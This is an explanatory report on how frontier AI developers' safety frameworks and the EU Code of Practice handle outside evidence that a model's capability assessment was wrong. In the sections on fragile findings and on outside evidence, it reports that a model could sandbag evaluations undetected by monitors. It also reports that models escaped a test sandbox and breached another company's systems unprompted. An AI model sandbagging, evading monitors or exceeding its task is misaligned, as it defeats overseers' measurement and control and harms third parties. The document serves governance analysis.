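# When a frontier AI developer should reopen a capability assessment after outside evidence

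## What a capability assessment concludes, and how outside evidence can upset it

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these companies publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test its models for and the protections it will add once a model has them. The practice began in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which describe the levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

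A framework sets out in advance what a company will do about a dangerous model. The company decides whether a particular model is dangerous through a capability assessment, which is its documented judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of whether the model has reached a threshold. The result of the latest assessment is the standing conclusion, and the company bases its current deployment and safeguards on it. If that conclusion wrongly places the model below a threshold, the public is using a model without the protections that the company's own framework requires, and possibly nobody inside the company knows.

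### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's threshold for biology is a useful example because the company has published both the threshold and several decisions about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biology, the first of two levels addresses the concern that terrorists will attack more often, and succeed more often, with known biological agents because a model supplies expertise they lack.

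A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only to the extent that it exceeds what the novice could have managed with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that only recites a textbook therefore falls short of High. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a company also can't clear a new model on the ground that last year's chatbot already gave the same help. The level above High is Critical, which a model reaches if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or carries out the whole engineering cycle without a human.

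Developers use proxies for the High threshold because nobody can test it directly without watching novices try to build a weapon. OpenAI's biology evaluations cover five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. The company runs automated tests first and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. Slower work can follow, including probing by human experts, wet-lab studies and evaluation by outside organisations.

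*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three broad types of assessment used across the industry. A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model supplies what experts think holds attackers back, such as skill at the lab bench. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying. In a threat simulation, the developer compares how novices with and without the model perform on a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack. Simulation comes closest to measuring how much the model would help a real attacker, but it takes too many resources to repeat for every model.

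At OpenAI, the results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that weighs the scores alongside everything else it knows, including how reliable it considers the tests. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

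Capability assessments often end without a clear yes or no. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user, it treated the model as High in biology even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). A staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same reasoning for gpt-5-thinking. A year later, the company was similarly cautious about cybersecurity, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

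These precautionary findings affect how much outside evidence can change. If a biologist proved that ChatGPT agent helps novices, the proof would confirm what OpenAI had already assumed. It would change little, because the safeguards for High are already on, unless it also pointed towards Critical. The same proof about a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High would remove the reason for releasing that model without those safeguards.

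The details above come from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework and may not last. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no replacement.

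### Why "the model can't do this" is a fragile finding

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but failed tests can't prove that it lacks one, because testers try only some of the possible ways to elicit it. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning, computing budget and repeated attempts to find out what a model can do.

When eliciting a model's capabilities, OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. It uses the highest settings, its best scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and a version of the model that almost never refuses, which may require training a separate variant. OpenAI still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. The system card for ChatGPT agent contains the same warning and lists further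 prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction, and different scaffolding as things that might get more out of the model.

A lower bound can't by itself support the claim that a model is below a threshold. Pretend for a moment that ability is a single number. Testers reach a score *m*. The model's full ability is *m* + *g*, where *g* is whatever they failed to draw out, and the threshold lies at *T*. The model is below the threshold only if

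*g* < *T* − *m*.

The tests measure only *m*. The developer has to estimate *g* from experience with earlier models and methods, and *T* depends partly on expert opinion about which score corresponds to real danger. So every negative finding includes a judgement that the unmeasured gap is smaller than the remaining distance to *T*. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers who leave a margin for better techniques or treat a result as valid for a limited time. The field is young, and no one yet knows how large the margin should be.

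The gap also grows after a release because elicitation methods often improve quickly, as the Forum notes. An ability that could not be elicited at launch may be elicited some months later. The original finding would then be out of date, even though the model had not changed.

Other weaknesses lie in what the tests measure. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails to devise new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Testers usually examine one model at a time, though an attacker could take ideas from one and practical detail from another. A trial with few participants may miss a real effect. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in adversarial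 tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, so it is evidence that Astra can do this, but not that it does so of its own accord.

Assessments can also overstate how dangerous a model is. A model with web access may look up the answers to a test and score higher than it would by reasoning alone. A simulation gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. These errors should be corrected, but they are less serious than wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because they lead to an unnecessary safeguard rather than a missing one.

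### What can arrive from outside

Outside evidence is information about a model's capabilities from people or events beyond the developer's own testing programme. There are at least six kinds. The incident in this list is real, and the other examples are invented to fit the biology threshold.

- A demonstration by an independent researcher: a biologist publishes transcripts in which the model guides a student through a laboratory step that it failed in the developer's tests.
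- A third-party evaluation: an outside organisation runs a controlled trial and finds that novices with the model beat novices with 2021 tools.
- A real incident: in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the company recounts in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.
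- A new elicitation method: months after release, someone publishes a scaffold that sharply raises scores on laboratory troubleshooting.
- A result on a comparable model: an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) with similar benchmark scores turns out to help novices.
- A new argument about the threat model: a virologist argues that novices fail mainly at rescuing botched experiments, while the developer had tested whether the model could recite protocols.

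These affect the standing conclusion in different ways. The biologist and the outside evaluators report on the model itself, and if they are right, *m* was too low. A new scaffold is only a reason to suspect a larger *g* until someone tries it on the model. The virologist's argument includes no new measurements, but it could overturn the conclusion without changing any test score, because it changes which scores should cause concern.

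Evidence about a comparable model will often be the weakest item, but it can undermine a relative assessment, which clears a new model because it performs no better than an older one that the developer judged safe. If the older model turns out to be dangerous, that reasoning fails for every model the developer cleared by comparison with it. An error in assessing one model can also carry over to models distilled or fine-tuned from it. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these models if it has found the original to be below High, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

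### Ability, safeguards and tendencies

An outside finding may concern what a model can do, what its safeguards let through, or what it tends to do without being asked. Only evidence of what the model can do directly contradicts a capability assessment. Much of the evidence circulated as proof that a company misjudged its model is about safeguards or tendencies instead.

The most common case is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Suppose someone posts one that makes a model discuss a pathogen. The post is safeguard evidence because it shows that a refusal failed. But OpenAI's assessment never relied on refusals, since the company tests a version that hardly refuses at all. Only the content of the answer could contradict the assessment. If the answer gives a novice working help beyond anything the tests drew out, the post is also capability evidence.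 If the answer is vague, wrong or available in a 2021 textbook, the assessment's conclusion stands, though a company that relies on refusals to contain a High model still has a serious problem.

Propensity evidence concerns what a model does unprompted, such as deceiving its user or exceeding the scope of its task. How well a model behaves can vary independently of how capable it is. For example, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and also more resistant to jailbreaks and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

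A real incident usually mixes evidence about capability, safeguards and propensity. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into another company's systems, which bears on capability. They got past controls that should have contained them, which bears on safeguards, although OpenAI had deliberately reduced some protections for the test. OpenAI also states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, which bears on propensity. To judge whether the incident contradicts a cybersecurity assessment, a reviewer has to consider the break-in separately and ask whether it needed more skill than the assessment had credited to the models.

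Evidence about propensity can still undermine a capability assessment indirectly. If outsiders showed that a model sandbags when it recognises a test, the developer could no longer treat a low biology score as a sign of low ability, even though the finding itself would not show what the model can do in biology. For such a model, OpenAI envisages either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score without it.

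By the developer's own account, its tests give a lower bound, so it should expect outsiders to get more from a model than it did, though usually not enough to reach the threshold. Reopening the assessment means no longer treating the conclusion as settled and beginning a full reassessment, with the complete set of evaluations, expert review and a formal decision. That is too much work to do for every such result. But a result that did refute the conclusion would look much the same at first, and it might come from someone who had no access to the low-refusal model and could not run a controlled trial. The developer therefore has to decide how strong outside evidence must be before it reopens the assessment.

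## What the published company frameworks say about new outside information

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all mention new information in their frameworks, but mostly in connection with failed safeguards, new model versions or scheduled dates rather than capability findings. The closest any of them comes to promising to reopen a finding is in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements.

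A company that ignores new outside information breaks its commitment if its framework says "we will review", but not if it says "we may review". A clause can require only weak evidence but commit the company to little in response, or require strong evidence before a large change. If the clause sets no deadline, it is hard to show that the company has broken its commitment.

In the earlier example of the biologist with the laboratory transcripts, suppose the developer had judged the model to be below its biology threshold and released it without the stronger safeguards. Suppose also that neither the model nor the product has changed since and that nobody has attempted an attack, so only the evidence is new.

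### The versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, as the newest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI plans to rewrite it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the plan followed Astra's approach to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

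OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

Anthropic revises its policy more often, with five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. All three companies say they expect their frameworks to change, so an outsider who relies on a clause should check that it is still there.

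### OpenAI has a rule for failing safeguards

The Preparedness Framework's firmest commitment to outsiders is about safeguards. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected, it "will validate the information being received" and review whether they are still sufficient. If someone posts a working jailbreak that makes a safeguard failure reasonably likely, OpenAI therefore has to check it, even without proof that it would have helped a terrorist.

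The phrase "information being received" suggests that OpenAI meant reports from other people. Several of the ways it lists to measure a safeguard depend on such reports: how many jailbreaks are found through monitoring and reports, what people find in public jailbreak bounties (which pay outsiders for breaking a model's refusals), and how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak.

OpenAI wrote no matching clause for capability findings. It says that it watches for changes in elicitation techniques and will "reassess our evaluations as needed". But evaluations are tests, so OpenAI could fully keep this promise by improving its biology tests for the next model, without retesting the model the public already uses. "As needed" also lets OpenAI decide when there is a need. And because the sentence is about new techniques, it covers a better scaffold published by an outsider more naturally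 than a worrying result.

The rules on which models to test have the same limitation. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't already address. It gives four kinds of example:

- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
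- a distilled model or minor update with an unexpectedly large jump in capability

Each of these involves something OpenAI has built or changed. The biologist's transcripts change neither the model nor its deployment. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases and could treat the model as covered, but OpenAI hasn't promised that the group will.

Several other provisions would let OpenAI act if it wanted to. The group can ask for more of the slower tests, which OpenAI calls deep dives. OpenAI also reviews its list of tracked capabilities when it learns "significant new information", which might cover the virologist's argument that the company has misunderstood what holds novices back. It also has an emergency procedure for risks that develop quickly.

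The most useful provision for the biologist may be one about preparation. OpenAI commits to starting work on the safeguards if a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal finding. This doesn't require proof, but OpenAI could start work on a safeguard well before putting it into use.

OpenAI also promises to track and investigate possible breaches of the framework, which any employee can report. This probably wouldn't help the biologist, even if a sympathetic employee passed on the transcripts, because a company can follow its framework and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

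OpenAI promises to validate reports about safeguards but makes no equivalent promise for capabilities. Capability claims can be harder to check. Someone at OpenAI can try a jailbreak in minutes, while testing whether a model really helps novices might take a controlled trial. That difference justifies a slower and more selective response to capability claims, but it doesn't explain why there is no promise to validate them. Wrongly assessing a capability is also usually worse than losing a safeguard. If one safeguard on a High model breaks, others such as monitoring and account bans may still work, but if OpenAI wrongly places a model below High, its framework doesn't require the High safeguards at all.

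Even without such a clause, OpenAI moved Astra from possibly Critical to Critical after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. This was fairly easy because the company had not yet released the model. It would be harder to announce that a model with millions of users had been above a threshold all along.

### OpenAI's legal framework comes closer

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California and European Union laws on frontier AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. But the second of its three biology tiers uses almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, so the biologist's evidence would be relevant to both documents.

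For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI has to complete a risk assessment if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for considering a model's risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". It will then update its Model Report, which records the results, "as appropriate".

This standard fits the biologist's case much better than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because it depends on whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold. If OpenAI accepted the risk because the model couldn't help a novice in the laboratory, then transcripts of the model doing so are direct evidence against that reason, even though the model hasn't changed since release. Reasonable grounds also require less than proof. The word "materially" excludes trivial results, such as a slightly better score from a model that is still far from the threshold.

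In this clause, OpenAI still doesn't quite promise to reopen an assessment when an outsider shows that it was wrong. Its examples of what might undermine the basis are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. They don't include the discovery that a model already had a capability when it was assessed. These are only examples, so that discovery could still count, but a company that preferred not to look could argue that it doesn't. The clause also has no deadline.

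OpenAI says that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If those conditions were specific, they could leave less room for argument when outside evidence appears. For example, OpenAI could write, "We would no longer rely on this finding if novices using the model completed the following laboratory step." An outside biologist would then know what to test, and OpenAI would have committed itself before it had a product to defend. A condition such as "significant new evidence of risk" would leave open what counts as significant until the evidence arrived. OpenAI doesn't undertake in the quoted passage to publish the conditions, and without seeing them outsiders wouldn't know what to test.

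OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The exception for unchanged capabilities could be a problem for the biologist, because only what people know about the model has changed. The transcripts would count as a change if OpenAI takes "capabilities" to mean what testers have drawn out of the model so far, but it doesn't say whether it does.

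Before a full assessment, OpenAI can run a light-touch check, a quick test of whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. The check requires only "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed", and the "may" makes this easier to satisfy than the bar for a full assessment. It is sensible to answer a weak signal with a quick test and a stronger one with a more demanding assessment. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these checks, so they are optional, even though they would be the easiest step for the company to promise.

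OpenAI handles safety incidents through a separate process that explicitly allows for outside reports. It may learn of a possible incident from its own monitoring, employees, users' support tickets and reporting forms, or "notification from regulators or the press". Its response plan includes procedures for deciding whether the event qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and whom to tell. A newspaper story about an attack in which someone used a model would clearly enter this process.

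A newspaper story about the biologist's transcripts might not describe an incident, because so far there has only been an experiment. Someone at OpenAI would presumably still read it, but they would have to decide whether a demonstration of ability counts as an incident. If it doesn't, the clause about reasonable grounds applies to the claim instead.

### Google looks for changes in its own models

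Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. Google runs a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

After that, a later version of the model needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It may also run light versions of its danger tests.

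Comparing a new model with its predecessor works well for catching improvements but poorly for catching old mistakes. Suppose Google had missed the ability that the biologist found, and the next version has it too but is otherwise only slightly better. That version shows no material increase, so it doesn't need a full assessment, and the mistake carries over. The same could happen with the version after that. The light danger tests might catch the mistake, unless they share the weakness that caused it.

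Google acknowledges that others may get more out of a model than it did. In a note on a different threshold, for AI research, it writes that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk. To allow for this, Google sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, so that an alert comes before a model reaches them. In the notation used earlier, it tries to keep *T* − *m* larger than any plausible *g*. This buffer helps only while it is larger than the capability Google's tests missed, and outside evidence is one of the few ways to discover that it is too small.

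The alert thresholds may also be the biologist's best way to get a response from Google. Google says they can be based on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". When a model reaches one, Google "will assess the proximity of the model" to the Critical Capability Level and analyse the risk, with outside experts as needed. If Google wrote its biology alert so that a result like the biologist's could trigger it, the transcripts would commit the company to this assessment. But Google describes the alerts only in general terms, and it chooses what goes into them.

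Google mentions outside evaluations explicitly, but in weaker terms. It says it conducts further analysis, including reviewing "external evaluations, and post-market monitoring as appropriate". It doesn't say what would make a review appropriate or what would follow from one.

Google is more specific about models that have reached one of its levels. It assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, and for a model at a Critical level it also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. It says these documents "may be updated" in response to monitoring, including information about incidents, and that material changes to a safety case will go to an internal governance body. These provisions don't help if a model was mistakenly placed below every level, because such a model has no safety case to update. Google deems its risk acceptable on the ground that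 it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute to severe harm.

Google also uses the phrase "reasonable grounds", but applies it to reviews of its framework. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Its sources for the review include "relevant high-quality research". A biologist who showed that Google's tests systematically miss what novices can do with a model would have an argument for an early review. That review might lead to better tests in future without changing the finding about the model already in use.

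### Anthropic works to a calendar

Under its first policy, Anthropic tested models every three months. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic (2026) mentions no further change to the interval in its summaries of versions 2.1 and 2.2, but it does say that version 2.1 added a promise to re-evaluate the thresholds themselves whenever the company moves to a new set of required safeguards.

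In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are in place, and gives a judgement of the overall risk. It covers every model that is publicly available when it comes out. It also covers internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones, including at least any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

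Anthropic's schedule used to be for testing models, but it is now for publicly explaining why the risk from all of them is justified. This is mostly an improvement for outsiders. The biologist doesn't have to convince anyone that the transcripts meet a bar, because Anthropic has to write about the model again anyway, and readers can see if the next report ignores the transcripts. But transcripts that arrive just after a report could go without a public answer for as long as six months, and anyone else could repeat the experiment in that time.

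Updates between scheduled reports could shorten the wait. According to Anthropic, version 3.3 "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Anthropic doesn't explain in that summary what triggers such an update, or whether an outsider's finding could.

Anthropic also aims to have credible, independent people review its Risk Reports. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request such a review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. A biologist who gets no useful response from Anthropic's staff might therefore persuade a reviewer, who would have some standing to ask why a Risk Report left out the transcripts.

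Anthropic is even more open than OpenAI about relying on outsiders for safeguards. The protections it lists for biology in version 3.4 include bug bounties and threat intelligence "for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". It also aims for its red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It sets no such goal for finding capabilities its tests missed.

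The biologist's transcripts would matter less at Anthropic than the example suggests. The company already plans to keep strong protections against novices who want to make known weapons, so the transcripts would change little, as with ChatGPT agent. Evidence about the next biology threshold, which covers novel weapons, could change more, but Anthropic redefined that threshold within a few months.

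In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In version 3.4, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A trial showing that a model significantly helped a team might therefore have been enough in March but not in July, when the model had to be able to replace a specialist. But a weapon not damaging enough to meet the older definition might meet the newer one. Anyone planning a long study of a model has to allow for the threshold changing before the results are in.

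Anthropic has also responded to outsiders when no clause required it to. Readers pointed out that the definition of the threshold for AI research in version 3.0 could mean either doubling the pace of progress in AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, less than six weeks after version 3.0. This correction changed only the wording and required little of the company, whereas correcting a finding about a model could mean restricting a product.

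### The clauses side by side

The table lists the main clauses on new information and shows where a company gives only examples of the evidence it has in mind.

| Company and trigger | Evidence named | Bar | Verb | Consequence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: safeguards fail | "Information being received" | "Reasonable evidence" | Will | Validate the information and review the safeguards | None |
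| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: elicitation improves | New techniques and best practices | "As needed" | Present tense ("reassess") | Reassess the evaluations | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: a rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | The rival's development or release | "Rigorously confirm" | Could | Lower safeguards, under three conditions | None |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework: the basis for accepting risk weakens | Examples: further training, new uses, a serious incident | "Reasonable grounds"; "materially undermined" | Will, "as appropriate" | Risk assessment, then an updated Model Report | None |
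| OpenAI, Governance Framework: regular check | None | None, but three exceptions | Will | Decide whether to update the Model Report | Every six months |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework: risk may have changed | Examples: an updated model, a changed risk profile | "Reason to believe" | May | Light-touch check | None |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework: possible incident | Monitoring, staff, users, regulators, press | A potential incident | Present tense ("dictates") | Decide whether it qualifies and how severe it is | None for this step |
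| Google: new version of a model | Google's own comparison with the last assessed version | Material increase that could undermine the reasons for accepting risk | "Is required" | New capability assessment | Linked to external release |
| Google: alert threshold reached | May include test results, expert views and other sources | Set by Google for each level | Will | Assess how close the model is and plan a response | None |
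| Google: outside evaluations | External evaluations, monitoring | "As appropriate" | Present tense ("conduct") | Further analysis | None |
| Google: monitoring of models at or above a level | Monitoring, incidents | None | May | Update the risk assessment, safety case or safeguards | None |
| Anthropic, from version 3.0: regular report | None | None | Will | Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months |

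Only the two scheduled clauses set a deadline in days or months. In every clause triggered by new evidence, the developer decides whether the evidence meets the threshold and how long to take to make that decision.

### Lowering safeguards takes more evidence, at least at OpenAI

Outside information can also lead a company to weaken its protections, most obviously when a rival releases a dangerous model with few of them. If terrorists can already get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce them, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than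 the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI requires stronger evidence for reports about a rival than for signs that its own safeguards are failing, where "reasonable evidence" is enough. The difference makes sense because believing a false report of a failed safeguard wastes some time, while a false report about a rival may lead OpenAI to weaken the protections on a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

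The contrast is smaller than the two phrases suggest, though. Reasonable evidence from an outsider leads only to a check and a review, not to a stronger safeguard. Before adding one, OpenAI would presumably want to confirm the problem, just as it would confirm the facts about a rival. The two cases differ mainly after confirmation, because OpenAI must meet three further conditions, including telling the public, to lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

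Weaker evidence about a rival can also influence OpenAI's deployment decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a new deployment are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, relying on "any public evidence" of those companies' safeguards. The requirement for rigorous confirmation applies when OpenAI adjusts the level of safeguards it requires, but OpenAI doesn't repeat it for these deployment decisions. A claim about a rival that is too uncertain to justify an announced change could therefore still make a new deployment look acceptable.

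Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when it judges whether a deployment is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few protections. It may also lower the security it recommends for a threshold when other public models are about as capable and less secure. Google sets no comparable standard of proof for these claims about other companies. If one of its own models reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the actual threshold, its response may include updating the alert threshold.

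Anthropic needs good evidence about its rivals before its stricter commitments bind it, whereas OpenAI needs such evidence before it can relax. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It has made commitments aimed at following those recommendations, but they apply where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

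Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument about measures that slow a developer greatly, such as a pause in development. It is much weaker for re-evaluation, because a company that spent a week checking a biologist's transcripts would fall very little behind its competitors.

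### How much the wording binds

Critics have long complained about loose language in these frameworks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 "clearly better" than the original but also "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. It objected that the passages on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works, and that without this level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The bars for outside evidence are also loose, because OpenAI defines neither "reasonable evidence" nor "rigorously confirm". Two honest reviewers could apply these terms to the biologist's transcripts and disagree.

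Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reaches a similar verdict on Google. It welcomes the new capability levels and the stronger security standard, but finds the section on governance thin and objects that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Internal judgement may be unavoidable when only the developer has access to a new model. It is harder to defend when the question is whether the developer's earlier judgement was wrong, because the people who made the mistake may also decide whether to look for it.

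The developers have good reasons to stay flexible about when to reassess a model. Google points out that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a company had written precise rules two years ago about which results require a new assessment, those rules would refer to tests that its current models may pass easily. Anthropic also acknowledges a drawback of its approach, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

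Anthropic's experience also led it in this direction. When it reviewed the first year of its policy, it found several places where it had not met the policy's exact requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and one of the two lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

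The same episode can be read as an argument for firm rules. Anthropic noticed that it was three days late because its policy set a specific deadline. It could then disclose and explain the lapse, and readers could decide whether it mattered. Google's framework provides for reviewing external evaluations "as appropriate", which sets no deadline, so nobody could tell whether a review was late.

Flexibility is also easier to justify for some steps than for others. Companies can reasonably leave the choice of tests open, because nobody can say in advance which experiments would settle a claim about a model that doesn't exist yet. But they don't need mature science to promise that someone qualified will read a serious claim, decide within a fixed time whether to run a light-touch check, and record their reasons. OpenAI already promises to validate reports that its safeguards are failing, and it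 could extend that promise to reports about capabilities without committing to a full reassessment each time.

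## What law and the EU Code of Practice require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to reopen an assessment after outside evidence, which the company frameworks leave out. Companies that sign it commit to a full reassessment if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their reasons for accepting a model's risk. The Code's examples include evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate, even if the model hasn't changed. California's law has no such duty and in most cases requires a report only after someone has been harmed.

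### A voluntary code for a vague law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) belongs to this category. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what this means in practice and that the Code should help by detailing the processes.

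Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

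A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, but it may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that ignored the biologist's transcripts wouldn't automatically have broken the law, but it would have to persuade the Commission in another way that it had met Article 55.

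### The duty to update a Model Report

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and explain the safety margins. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The update duty is in Measure 7.6, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text. It gives five examples of reasonable grounds:

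- One of the conditions listed in the Model Report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as the tools and computing power available to it) have changed materially or will do so.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
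- Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the evaluations, materially improved the best evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment "is materially inaccurate".

The last example covers the biologist. External validity is how well test results predict what a model does outside the test. If a model failed a laboratory step in the developer's tests but helps students complete that step in practice, the tests probably had low external validity. The virologist who argued that developers were testing the wrong skill could rely on the same example, as could someone who published a much better scaffold. OpenAI's version of this clause omits the example, so the Code is the better document for an outsider to cite.

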